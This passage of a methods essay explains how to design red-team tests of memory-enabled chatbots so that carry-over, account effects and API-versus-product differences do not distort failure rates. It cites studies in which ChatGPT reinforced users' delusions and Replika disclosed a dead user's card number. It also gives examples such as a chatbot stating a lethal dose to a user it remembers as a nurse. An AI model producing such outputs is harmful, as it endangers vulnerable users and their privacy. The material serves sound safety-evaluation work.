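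The tester can replace the assumed ρ only by collecting new data. She could draw ten tests at random from each study and run these 60 in six fresh accounts, ten per account. Each account should get a mixture of subjects, or she will repeat the Center for Countering Digital Hate's problem. She should also run the same 60 tests in the original account in the same week, because the model may have changed since the first run. If nothing has changed and her account is typical, about 15 of the 60 should fail.

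If 16 now fail in the original account and 6 in the fresh ones, something about the original account probably affects the results. If about 6 fail in both, a model update is a likely explanation, although the original account has also stored more since the first run. If about 15 fail in both, her original figure looks more typical, at least of new accounts.

The draw has to be random, because a prompt that failed once won't necessarily fail again. If a tester reran only the 60 failures because people will ask about those, then with an overall failure rate of 25% and a ρ of 0.5 within prompts, only about 38 would fail again even under identical conditions. She could easily mistake the roughly 22 that passed for an effect of the account.

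Outsiders can do some of this if the tester publishes her prompts. *Beyond Simulations* took 30 prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and sent each to four models 100 times. It followed every answer with "This is for a presentation" and scored both answers, which produced 24,000 responses. That should give a precise failure rate for each prompt, but the study would still cover only 30 prompts however many times it repeated them.

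## Designs that keep tests from sharing state

Before starting, a tester can prevent carry-over by stopping her tests from either writing to memory or reading it.

Starting a new chat used to be enough to separate tests for most purposes, and Willison described it in 2024 as a fresh start. That stopped being true of ChatGPT on 10 April 2025, when memory began to draw on all of a user's past chats, a change Willison (2025) criticised in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*. With memory on, a test in a new chat can now draw on earlier tests and influence later ones.

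### Temporary and incognito chats

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer a chat that stays out of the account's history, but these chats differ in what they still receive.

According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users choose between two kinds of temporary chat before sending the first message. An unpersonalized chat uses no memory, custom instructions or plugins, while a personalized one can use all three. Neither kind creates or updates memories. But if a tester saves the chat afterwards, it becomes a regular chat that ChatGPT can use in later answers. She can avoid this by copying the conversation into her own records instead.

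Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT: Temporary chat can now use your saved memories* (2026) dates this choice to 27 August 2026 and reports that temporary chats are unpersonalized by default. According to an older OpenAI help page, temporary chats ignored memory but still followed custom instructions. A red-team report that mentions only "temporary chats" could therefore mean any of three conditions, depending on when the testers ran the tests and which option they chose.

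Claude's incognito chats neither use memory nor add to it. But according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, Claude can still see the user's personal preferences and custom styles. If a tester has set a preference for short answers without warnings, it can affect every incognito test. Anthropic doesn't specify whether an incognito chat can search older regular chats, so she should also turn off chat search, which has its own switch.

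According to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*, a temporary chat in Gemini doesn't personalize responses, saves nothing for later personalization and can't use connected apps. Gemini may still use the person's location.

ChatGPT may use its safety summaries even in a temporary chat. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), these summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may extend the method to biology and cyber security. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time but doesn't say how long. For tests on these subjects, separate accounts prevent carry-over more reliably than temporary chats in one account.

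### Switches, deletions and fresh browsers

Turning off memory for the whole account stops ChatGPT from using it for personalization, but the chats stay in the history. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the tester turns memory on again, so 240 clean tests could all enter the account's memory a week later. With Claude's "pause" setting, by contrast, Anthropic doesn't add conversations from the pause to memory afterwards.

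Some ChatGPT accounts have separate switches for saved memories and chat history. Turning off saved memories also turns off chat history, but turning off chat history leaves saved memories on.

Deletion is harder to get right. The same fact may be in a saved memory, the memory summary, the original chat, a file and a connected app, and the tester has to remove it from each. In both ChatGPT and the current version of Claude, deleting a chat doesn't delete a memory made from it. Deletions in ChatGPT also don't take effect immediately, and Google says that deleting an email or photo from a connected app may not change Gemini's answers for days.

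A fresh browser profile removes cookies and saved logins, but the chatbot's memory belongs to the account and returns when the tester logs in. Logging in through the browser's incognito mode, which is easy to confuse with the chatbot's own incognito mode, doesn't prevent this either, although Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here’s how to use it* recommends it to people who don't want Claude to remember a conversation. The page also suggests deleting the chat afterwards, which worked with Claude's earlier memory system but doesn't with the current one.

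A new account starts without memories, but its first regular chat can create some, so the tester needs a new account for every test or isolated chats within each account. Giving each study its own project takes less work. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, and ChatGPT has a project-only memory setting. Tests within a study could still affect each other, but one study could not affect another through memory.

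The table compares the resets by what tests still share after each one:

| Reset | Memory and past chats | Profile and custom instructions | Plan and hidden assignments | Tester and period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chat, memory on | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| ChatGPT temporary chat, unpersonalized | Not shared, except safety context | Custom instructions not shared | Shared | Shared |
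| ChatGPT temporary chat, personalized | Existing memory shared, nothing added | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Claude incognito chat | Memory not shared | Preferences and styles shared | Shared | Shared |
| Gemini temporary chat | Not shared | Not shared, except location | Shared | Shared |
| Memory and past-chat reference off | Not shared, except safety context in ChatGPT | Shared | Shared | Shared |
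| Memories and chats deleted after each test | Not shared once every copy is gone | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Fresh browser profile, same login | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Fresh account for each test | Not shared | Not shared if left blank | Same plan if chosen, new assignments | Shared |
| Plain API call | Not shared | Not shared | The API's settings replace the product's | Shared |

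Most of these resets affect only memory. If the tester runs all 240 tests in unpersonalized temporary chats, she can reasonably treat them as independent for a claim about her account. The tests still share an account term, so she has no more evidence about other accounts than before.

### ChatGPT in temporary chats and through the API

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues combined two of these resets in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They used 14 opening messages in which the user seems manic, suspects a conspiracy or has an odd theory. In one, the user has slept for two hours and says the building's lifts stop at whichever floor the user thinks of. The researchers ran each opening with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both in the chat product and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The language model Kimi K2 played the user, and research assistants copied its messages into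 ChatGPT by hand.

For the chat product, they opened new accounts on the paid Plus plan, which had no history, and held every conversation in a temporary chat, which kept history from building up. They did this so that the order of conversations within an account would not affect the results. Otherwise, a user's recent message saying "I AM THE AXIS" might have affected ChatGPT's answer to the same user's question about vaccine contracts.

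Two research assistants graded each reply for four negative behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four positive ones, such as suggesting outside help. They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3. The average totals per reply, with standard errors in brackets, were:

| Model and route | Negative behaviours | Positive behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
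| ChatGPT-4o, chat | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| ChatGPT-5, chat | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

Kirgis and colleagues calculated these standard errors from the 14 conversations in each condition, not the 280 replies. The conversation is the right unit because every reply builds on the ones before it.

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API, with a difference in negative behaviours of 5.3 (standard error about 2 if we treat the two sets of conversations as independent). ChatGPT-5 did slightly better through the API, but chance could explain the differences of 0.3 for negative behaviours (standard error 0.8) and 1.8 for positive ones (standard error 1.0).

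A team that used only the API would have ranked the two models correctly but overestimated the gap between them. ChatGPT-4o showed 6.5 times as much negative behaviour as ChatGPT-5 through the API, compared with 3.3 times in the chat product. ChatGPT-5 showed 17 times as much positive behaviour as ChatGPT-4o through the API, but only about a third more in the product. No single correction factor would fix this, even for one model. ChatGPT-4o showed more delusion reinforcement and escalation through the API than in the product, but the difference was largest at the start of a conversation and was gone after turn 15.

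An API call removes memory but may also remove safeguards that the red team wants to test. OpenAI's documentation describes the ChatGPT-5 version in the API as the one ChatGPT was using, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the standing instructions, tools, safety filters and some of the training could still differ. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might send sensitive conversations to a different model, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign that the API did this. Such routing is meant for conversations like those about delusions. Wang, Baumann and colleagues also found that API scores don't reliably carry over to the web product.

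This makes the API useful for finding attacks cheaply, as long as the tester then repeats the successful ones in the product. She would also need to repeat some of the unsuccessful ones, because ChatGPT-5 did no worse through the API than in the product.

No reset removes the effect of when the tests were run. In October, the researchers tested ChatGPT-5 through the API with 14 openings from the SpiralBench benchmark, then compared the results with SpiralBench's own August results for the same openings. Negative behaviours were about ten times as common as positive ones in August, but by October the positive ones clearly outnumbered the negative.

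### Waiting between tests

Researchers who audit web search dealt with carry-over before chatbots had memory. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues noticed that when they searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop "urban outfitters", the second search returned results about Hawaii, although they were in Boston. They called this the carry-over effect.

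To find out how long the carry-over lasted, the researchers opened two browsers. In one they searched for a first term, waited, and searched for a second. In the other they searched only for the second. They varied the wait and repeated the experiment 50 times with different pairs of terms. For "test" followed by "touring", the two browsers shared an average of seven of ten results when the wait was under ten minutes, partly because Google had added pages about Turing tests in the first browser. The carry-over disappeared after ten minutes, so the researchers waited at least 11 minutes between searches in their other experiments. People without accounts had the same carry-over, so logging out would not have prevented it.

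The waiting time applied only to that product. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) extended the study under the same title and reported no carry-over on Bing or DuckDuckGo.

A red-teamer can copy the experiment but can't rely on its 11-minute pause to prevent carry-over, because chatbot memory is meant to last for months. A pause may even make carry-over more likely by giving ChatGPT's background process time to turn the last test into a memory. Waiting makes more sense after a deletion, which may need time to take effect.

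Copying the experiment also takes more tests, because each search gave Hannak and colleagues ten results to compare, while a red-team test gives only a pass or a failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 25% to 40%, the tester would need about 150 tests that follow an earlier attack and 150 that don't.

Two of their other precautions are easier to adopt. They sent each search from all accounts at the same time, so that changes over time affected every account equally. They also made one account in each experiment an exact duplicate of another. Any difference between those two was noise, for example from A/B tests, so they counted only larger differences as personalization.

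They also found a shared influence that a new account does not remove. Nine of the 22 machines they rented in an Amazon data centre in Virginia received British search results whichever account they used, probably because Google had placed the machines' network addresses in the United Kingdom. Gemini can use location too, so a tester who opens ten accounts at one desk should expect them to share this influence.

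### Checking that a reset worked

The tester can check a reset by planting a harmless fact that the chatbot couldn't guess, for example that her neighbour's parrot is called Brindlewick. She can mention the parrot in a regular chat and ask for its name in an isolated one to check whether isolated chats read memory, then do the reverse to check whether they write to it. She also has to try it with two regular chats, because if the chatbot can't recall the name there, its failure to recall it in the other two checks doesn't show that the isolation works.

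One question is not enough, because these systems retrieve memories only some of the time. If a leak appears in one chat in ten, she would miss it 35% of the time with ten questions and would need 29 to bring that below 5%. She should use a new planted fact for each check and ask again after a few days, in case the memory forms slowly.

The parrot can't reveal every leak, because it would not appear in a safety summary or in a memory that holds only a general impression of the user. The chatbot may also retain a trace that it can't turn into an answer. One Gemini account, for example, no longer had the number of cats its user owned but still had a record of a change concerning cats.

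As a second check, the tester runs a fixed set of, say, 40 prompts at the start and again at the end. Some results will change by chance, but about equally in both directions. If ten prompts go from refusal to failure and two go the other way, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. A model update could also cause it, so she should run the same prompts on the same two dates in a similar account that she leaves unused in between. If the results shift there too, her tests are probably not the cause.

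Randomising the order of the tests keeps differences between topics from being mistaken for carry-over, though it doesn't prevent carry-over itself. The tester can then compare early tests with late ones, and tests that follow another on the same topic with tests that don't. If the reset between tests worked, neither a test's position nor the topic of the test before it should affect the result.

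The second comparison is useful because Guo and colleagues found that memories mainly affected related requests, but it is not very sensitive. With 240 tests on six subjects, only about 40 would follow a test on the same subject, so a difference of less than about 15 percentage points would not be significant. The tester could make the comparison more sensitive by placing more tests on the same subject next to each other, as long as she chooses the pairs at random.

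### Whether an isolated test describes anyone's account

Critics can object that isolation removes the memory most users have. Anthropic turns Claude's memory on by default on its personal plans, so a test without it uses a setting that many people have never chosen. Blank accounts can also get different results from real ones in web search. Hannák and colleagues compared real users with fresh accounts and found that 11.7% of Google results and 15.8% of Bing results differed because of personalization.

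Isolated chats can also lack functions that ordinary chats have. In the newest version of Claude, incognito chats can't create files or run code, and temporary chats in Gemini can't use connected apps. No number of tests in these chats can reveal a failure that needs one of the missing functions. A chatbot that states a lethal dose only to a user it remembers as a nurse would also pass every isolated test. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory makes chatbots reinforce delusions more, but say their study could not test this.

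The main reply is that an isolated test gives a clean baseline. A developer can repeat it without the tester's history, and the tester can compare it with results from accounts that have memories. Isolated tests also resemble how some real people use a model, since everyone starts with an empty account and a person planning something harmful has a reason to keep the conversation out of their history.

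This reply is convincing as long as nobody reads the baseline as a limit, since memory can raise or lower the failure rate.

As a compromise, the tester can use ChatGPT's personalized temporary chats, which read the account's memory but don't add to it, so every test can start from the same realistic memory state. Al-Tawaha and colleagues similarly tested their office assistants with a read-only copy of the memory. Claude has no equivalent chat, but the tester could export its memory, then reset it and import the copy before each study. Anthropic calls import and export experimental, so she should check that the restored topics match the originals.

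With ChatGPT, she could also assign each of her 240 tests at random to a personalized or an unpersonalized temporary chat. The difference in failure rates would estimate the effect of everything the account adds, including custom instructions and plugins. To measure memory alone, she would have to leave the instructions blank and disconnect the plugins. With 120 tests of each kind, she would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 25% without personalization to 42% with it, but would often miss a smaller effect. She should not use the account for regular chats until she finishes, because ChatGPT could add them to the memory she is trying to keep constant.

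## Designs that vary accounts, sessions and profiles

Isolating tests can prevent carry-over, but a tester who runs them all in one account still can't tell how much accounts differ. She needs several accounts for that, and how she divides the prompts and memory settings among them determines which differences she can measure.

### Nested and crossed designs

In a nested design, each account gets different prompts, while in a crossed design, every account gets every prompt. With 12 accounts and 240 tests, the tester could write 240 prompts and use each one once (nested), or write 20 and run them all in every account (crossed).

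Whether the nested or crossed design is better depends on the claim. With the earlier ρ values of 0.05 between accounts and 0.5 between prompts, and an overall failure rate of 25%, the standard error for the average failure rate over new accounts and new prompts is 3.9 points in the nested design and 7.6 in the crossed one. The crossed design's error is larger because its 20 prompts are a small sample of the attacks people might try, and running them in 12 accounts doesn't make that sample larger.

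The crossed design is better for measuring how much accounts differ, because every account gets the same attacks. Under the same assumptions, chance would produce 31% of the variance between the accounts' failure rates in the crossed design and 49% in the nested one. A nested design also works only if the tester assigns prompts to accounts at random, not by subject as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did.

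A crossed design can also reveal an interaction between accounts and prompts, meaning that some prompts work only in some accounts. This is likely when accounts have memory, since a note about nursing might affect a question about drug doses but not a request for malware. But if the tester runs each prompt only once per account, she can't separate the interaction from the randomness of the model's answers. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, a tutorial on experiments with participants and test items, makes the same point about designs in which each participant sees each item once. With 240 tests, the tester could separate the two by running ten prompts twice in each of 12 accounts.

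### Paired designs

In a paired design, the tester runs each account with memory on and with memory off, and compares the two failure rates. The account term cancels out of this comparison. The tester has to randomize the order of the settings so that a model update halfway through doesn't look like an effect of memory.

Medical researchers use the same design when clinics switch between two treatments, and call it a cluster crossover trial. *Optimal Sample Size Calculation in Cost-Effectiveness Longitudinal Cluster Randomized Trials* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with one term for each cluster and another for each cluster in each period. If each account is a cluster and each week is a period, the second term would cover week-to-week changes specific to that account, such as a feature that the provider switches on for it. This term doesn't cancel when an account's week with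 memory on is compared with its week with memory off.

Suppose two tests in one account have a correlation of 0.05 if they run in the same week and 0.02 if they don't. With 12 tests a week, a team that switches memory on or off only between weeks needs about 38% more accounts than one that uses both settings every week. Assigning the setting at random to each test is therefore better, provided that the tests with memory on don't add to memory. ChatGPT's personalized temporary chats meet that condition.

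Deleting memories is a poor substitute for switching memory off. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited memory in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They gave each product the details of invented people, deleted all chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked about the details one by one. ChatGPT still answered correctly 26.7% of the time, compared with 35.0% when they had deleted only the chats. After full deletion, the rates were 0.6% for Claude and zero for Gemini, but they rose to 5.0% for Claude and 7.9% for Gemini when the original text had contained cues such as "remember".

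Some of ChatGPT's right answers may have been guesses, because the design included no account that had never received the details. Even so, a tester who deletes memories to create her "off" setting may be testing an account that still has most of its memory. She also can't randomise the order of the settings, because an account can't return to its earlier state after a deletion.

Pairing removes the differences between accounts' failure rates, but not the differences in how accounts respond to memory. Suppose the effect of memory varies between accounts with a standard deviation of 8 points, and a tester runs 120 prompts in one account, each once with memory on and once with it off. Under the earlier assumptions about prompts, the standard error is about 3.8 points for the effect in that account and 8.8 points for the average effect over all accounts. She can't calculate the second figure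 from her own results, because estimating the variation between accounts requires more than one account.

Doubling the number of prompts would reduce the 8.8 points only to 8.4, while dividing the original 120 prompts among ten accounts would reduce them to 4.5. Running more pairs of tests in one account would still give her only one replicate of how accounts respond to memory.

| Design | What the tester can estimate | What remains mixed together |
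|---|---|---|
| Nested, prompts assigned at random | Variance between accounts | Prompt differences and randomness in answers |
| Crossed, one test per combination | Variance between accounts and between prompts | Account-by-prompt interaction and randomness in answers |
| Crossed, repeated tests | Both variances, the interaction and the randomness | Account and profile, if each account has its own profile |
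| Paired, one account | Effect of memory in that account | The average effect and that account's own response |
| Paired, several accounts | Average effect, and how much it varies between accounts | Individual memories within each profile |

### Copied memory states

Switching memory on or off adds or removes every item at once. To find out which item matters, the tester can load one profile into many fresh accounts and change a single item in half of them. For example, 12 accounts might hold profiles of a 34-year-old woman who lives in Leeds, owns a dog and plays badminton. She is a nurse in six of them and a bookkeeper in the other six. Replacing the job is better than deleting it, because deletion would also make the profile shorter.

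A product may not store every detail of a profile loaded into it. In a preliminary comparison, Jarin and colleagues pasted in text that contained 12 personal details and cues to remember them. ChatGPT stored all 12 and Claude stored nine. Copilot stored 11 when the request for help came in a separate message and eight when it came in the same message as the text. Two copies of a profile may therefore hold different facts. Questions about individual details recovered, on average, 21 percentage points more of the profile than the memory list in the settings displayed, so the list is not a reliable check. A tester can check more reliably by asking about each item in a chat that reads memory but doesn't add to it.

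She can avoid these problems by putting the profile into the input of each API call, which produces exact copies with almost no effort. But she is then testing an imitation of the product's memory. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) says that auditing a programmed copy of a chatbot is faster, probably cheaper and allows more prompts, but the results may not match those from the actual chatbot. It advises auditors to consider what they know about the underlying model and the standing instructions, and whether the product has additional safeguards.

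It considers the educational chatbot Khanmigo a good candidate for copying because its underlying model is public and users may be able to extract its instructions. ChatGPT's memory is harder to copy because outsiders don't know exactly what it retrieves for each prompt. Wang, Baumann and colleagues found differences between the API and the web product even with memory off. A sensible compromise is to compare many versions of a profile through the API, then repeat the most important comparisons in real accounts.

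Changing one item still doesn't show why it matters. If nurse accounts fail more often, the cause may be the user's stated profession, or it may be the presence of any medical word in the input. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (Gupta, 2026) solved a similar problem by shuffling ratings. Two small open models used 24 of a person's earlier ratings to predict how that person would rate new items. Gupta compared predictions made with no history, the full history, and a permuted history that attached the person's own ratings to the wrong items.

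For Qwen, one of the models, the average error on a set of coat ratings was 1.69 points on a scale from 1 to 5 with no history, 1.22 with the permuted history and 1.07 with the full history. About three quarters of the improvement remained when the ratings were attached to the wrong coats, so much of the benefit may have come from knowing whether someone tends to give high or low ratings. Comparing only the full history with no history would have made the whole improvement look like the result of knowing the person's tastes. For film ratings, matching the ratings to the right films made little difference, and the effect was not statistically clear.

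A red-teamer can also rearrange the details in a profile. For example, "the user is a nurse and her sister is a bookkeeper" becomes "the user is a bookkeeper and her sister is a nurse." The words and length stay the same, but the user no longer has the medical job. If the model still states the lethal dose as often as before, the user's stated profession is probably not the reason it does so.

### Why profiles need sampling too

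Twelve copies of the nurse profile are 12 replicates of an account with that profile, but only one replicate of a profile. They could all share a peculiarity, such as a model that reacts oddly to badminton. For the average over all profiles, the variance is

profile variance/number of profiles + copy variance/number of accounts + residual variance/number of tests

Copy variance is the variance between accounts that hold the same profile, for example because of hidden assignments. Suppose the standard deviation is 9 points between profiles and 4 between copies, which together correspond to a ρ of about 0.05. With 240 tests in 12 accounts, and ignoring differences between prompts, the standard errors are:

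| Profiles | Accounts per profile | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9.5 points |
| 2 | 6 | 7.0 points |
| 6 | 2 | 4.7 points |
| 12 | 1 | 3.9 points |

Giving every account its own profile is best for estimating an average. Using two accounts per profile makes the estimate somewhat less precise, but lets the tester separate the effect of the profile from that of the account.

*FORGETMENOT* is a large study of only two profiles, both invented people with 83 personal details each. Jarin and colleagues collected about 3,800 conversations in June and July 2026, covering five products, two ways of feeding in personal details, three memory settings and five types of question, with three repeats of each configuration. The repeats show how consistently the products treated those two people, but not how they would treat anyone else, and Jarin and colleagues call for more personas in future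 work. Some differences between products are so large that they may well hold for other people. After ordinary conversations, for example, ChatGPT had stored 81% of the details and Claude 31%.

*Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2026), a smaller audit, examined how chatbots handle the data of users who have died. The researchers invented three people and opened one ChatGPT account and one Replika account for each. They entered details such as a name, an age and a fake credit card number, waited a day and asked six questions. In one, they posed as a friend of the dead user and asked for the user's age and card number. ChatGPT consistently refused to disclose personal data, while Replika disclosed it.

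Replika's disclosure shows that the failure can happen, but ChatGPT's refusals are weaker evidence. Even if the three accounts were a random sample, finding no disclosures in them would be consistent with a disclosure rate of up to 63% across accounts. Because each person had only one account on each chatbot, the design also can't separate the effect of the invented person from that of the account. van Kempen and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

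Testing several profiles helps less if the tester reports only their average. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to recommend products such as customer-management software. They combined each of ten personas with eight prompts, or with four for Anthropic's model, and ran each combination ten times. Each persona was a short introduction at the start of the prompt, such as that of a solo founder or a buyer at a large company. The researchers work at Unusual, a company with an interest in how AI systems present brands.

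The study measured overlap as the number of brands two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. Repeated lists for the same persona had an average overlap of 0.42 to 0.51, depending on the model, while lists for different personas had 0.22 to 0.35. The true gap may be larger, because the lists for the same persona came from five runs each and the others from ten, and lists from fewer runs tend to be less stable. The market leaders changed little between personas, but up to 75% of the recommendations among mid-sized brands changed. A single list averaged over all ten personas would have hidden these changes.

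An average failure rate can also hide differences between profiles. If nine profiles fail in 5% of tests and the tenth in 60%, the average is 10.5%, which matches none of them. The tester should report the rate for every profile.

Jack and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the prompts but not the personas, so the intervals describe what might happen with new prompts and the same ten personas. The researchers chose those personas by hand. To support a claim about buyers in general, they would have had to sample personas and resample them in the analysis. Red-teamers could easily leave the same gap. Gupta's intervals treat people as the unit, with 200 in each of two datasets, but they don't cover new items.

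*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) shows one way to sample profiles. Its software gives each invented person a gender, age, race, education level and one of nine political types. It then picks a home city at random from American cities with at least 50,000 inhabitants, favoring larger ones. For red-teaming, demographic traits are not enough, because the memories that matter may concern a job, an illness or an earlier conversation.

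### Invented users and real ones

Accounts with invented histories are called sock puppet accounts. The tester knows everything she has put into them, can copy them, and can use dangerous prompts without involving anyone else, but they are less realistic than real users' accounts. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues compared simulated identities with real accounts, using answers from 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users that apparently come from the field study described earlier.

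When the researchers added "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for films, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* every time. With the equivalent sentence for a white user, it recommended the film 6% of the time. Among the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black, only one got that recommendation. Stating an identity in the prompt produced a difference that was almost absent among real users. A red-teamer who writes "the user is a nurse" at the top of a short profile may similarly overstate the effect of a job that appears once among hundreds of notes in a real account.

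Real users bring realistic histories but give the tester little control. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour. They limited each person to 13 questions because many people in a pilot dropped out when there were more. At that limit, 240 tests need at least 19 people. The researchers also withheld most of the raw answers because these often contained personal details, which makes it harder for others to check the scoring.

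A more serious obstacle for red-teaming is that a team can't reasonably ask members of the public to request nerve-agent instructions from their own accounts, because the provider might suspend the accounts or the chatbot might treat their owners differently afterwards.

Sock puppets take work and money to set up. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers set up email accounts, rented 100 home internet addresses and matched each account's language and time zone to its supposed location in the United States. Separate addresses also help avoid the shared location that affected Hannák and colleagues' rented machines.

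Donated memories could combine the advantages of both. Users would consent to share their stored memories, as participants did in the study by Dash and colleagues. The team would then remove identifying details and load copies into test accounts. The profiles would come from real people, but the team would run all the dangerous prompts in accounts it controls. The copies would still lack the original chats unless users donated those too.

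### How many accounts a budget should buy

Opening an account, verifying it and giving it a history takes much longer than running one more test. Let *a* be the cost of an account and *t* the cost of a test. With *k* accounts and *m* tests in each, the total cost is k(a + mt), and the variance of the average failure rate is (V/k)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]. For a fixed budget, the best *m* is the one that makes the product of cost and variance smallest. Leaving out the constant *V*, that product is

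aρ + t(1 − ρ) + mtρ + a(1 − ρ)/m

Only the last two terms depend on *m*. One rises with *m* and the other falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

tests per account = √[(cost of an account/cost of a test) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Survey statisticians have used this kind of calculation for decades. Aliaga and Ren (2006) explain that the best number of interviews per area depends on the intraclass correlation and on the cost of an area relative to an interview. *Optimal allocation of subjects in a cluster randomized trial* (Singh and Yadav, 2018) traces related work on trials with a limited budget back to 1997.

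If an account costs as much as 40 tests and ρ is 0.05, the rule gives √(40 × 19), or about 28 tests per account. For 240 tests, that means about nine accounts. Together they cost as much as 600 tests. The same budget could buy other combinations:

| Accounts | Tests in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 9.8 points |
| 3 | 480 | 5.9 points |
| 6 | 360 | 4.5 points |
| 9 | 240 | 4.2 points |
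| 12 | 120 | 4.8 points |
| 14 | 40 | 7.2 points |

The exact number of accounts matters little between six and 12, which helps because the tester has to guess ρ before she starts. The rule gives about 100 tests per account if ρ is 0.004, the rough estimate from the blank ChatGPT accounts, and 13 if ρ is 0.2. If she uses nine accounts and the true ρ is 0.2, her standard error is 6.9 points, compared with 6.6 for the best division of the budget. If the true ρ is 0.004, it is 2.9 points, compared with 2.5.

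She could also start with a few accounts, estimate ρ from them and then decide how many more to open. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* describes this approach for medical trials, but warns that nobody knows when an early estimate of ρ becomes stable enough to use. Three or four accounts are almost certainly too few. It is safer to set a minimum number of accounts in advance and use the early results only to raise it.

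### A design for the 240 tests

The tester who ran six studies in one account could have divided the same 240 tests among ten accounts. The budget rule gives nine, but 240 divides evenly by ten. She would open all ten accounts on the same plan and give each a different profile, drawn at random from a collection of donated memories. She would leave the custom instructions blank and connect no other apps.

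She draws ten prompts from each of her six studies, for a total of 60. A computer assigns 12 prompts to each account, two from each study, and every prompt goes to two accounts. This design is a compromise between nesting and crossing. Sixty prompts are a much better sample of attacks than 20, and the overlap between accounts helps to distinguish effective prompts from unsafe accounts.

The tester runs each account's prompts twice, once with memory on and once with it off. In ChatGPT, these would be a personalized and an unpersonalized temporary chat, so that no test adds to the account's memory. A computer shuffles the 24 tests in each account, and the tester runs a few from every account each day to spread the effect of any model update. The tester then removes any details that would reveal the memory setting, and someone who doesn't know the setting scores the answers.

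To estimate the effect of memory, she subtracts each account's failure rate with memory off from its rate with memory on, and averages the ten differences. Her 95% interval uses a *t* distribution with nine degrees of freedom, so it extends 2.26 standard errors to each side. Under the assumptions used for the paired design, and if the effect is similar for all prompts, the standard error is about 4.5 points. The design would then have about an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 14 points, but it would often miss an effect of 5 or 10 points.

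For the failure rate with memory on, she fits a mixed model to all the tests:

result = overall rate + effect of memory + account term + account's own response to memory + prompt term + residual

The standard error for new accounts and new prompts would be about 5.7 points, even though only half of the tests have memory on. In the earlier example with 40 prompts in a single account, it was 11 points.

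Gupta published the prompts, the analysis code and the main comparisons before running the evaluation, and kept all 150 invalid outputs in the results. The tester should do the same with tests that end in an error or a lockout. Her report should include:

- the number of accounts and profiles, how she chose them, and the plan, dates and memory settings
- the failure rate of each account with memory on and with it off, as well as the averages
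- the estimated ρ with its interval, which will be wide with only ten accounts
- the order of the tests, and every test that she repeated or left out

She can then draw conclusions about users like the donors, on that plan and during that period. People who donate their memories may differ from those who don't, and an attacker who fills an account with misleading memories may differ from both.

### Practical limits

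Ten accounts may be difficult to open. A provider may require a phone number for each one, and its terms may restrict automated use, false identities or multiple accounts. A team should check the current terms and ask the provider for permission if they forbid the design.

Jarin and colleagues had to log in to their test accounts by hand, solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block software) and completing two-factor authentication, before their program could take over. They used one account at a time on each platform and didn't try to get around usage limits. Data collection took about 400 hours of running time over two months. They left out Grok because its bot detection blocked their program, and Mistral's assistant because free accounts allowed only about 25 messages a day. Meta AI and Perplexity dropped their memory features during the study.

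A provider could remove most of these obstacles by copying an account with its complete memory state, keeping the model version fixed, and recording which memories each test received and which hidden assignments each account had. With that access, a red team could vary one memory at a time in the real product without opening accounts by hand, though it would still have to choose which profiles to copy.
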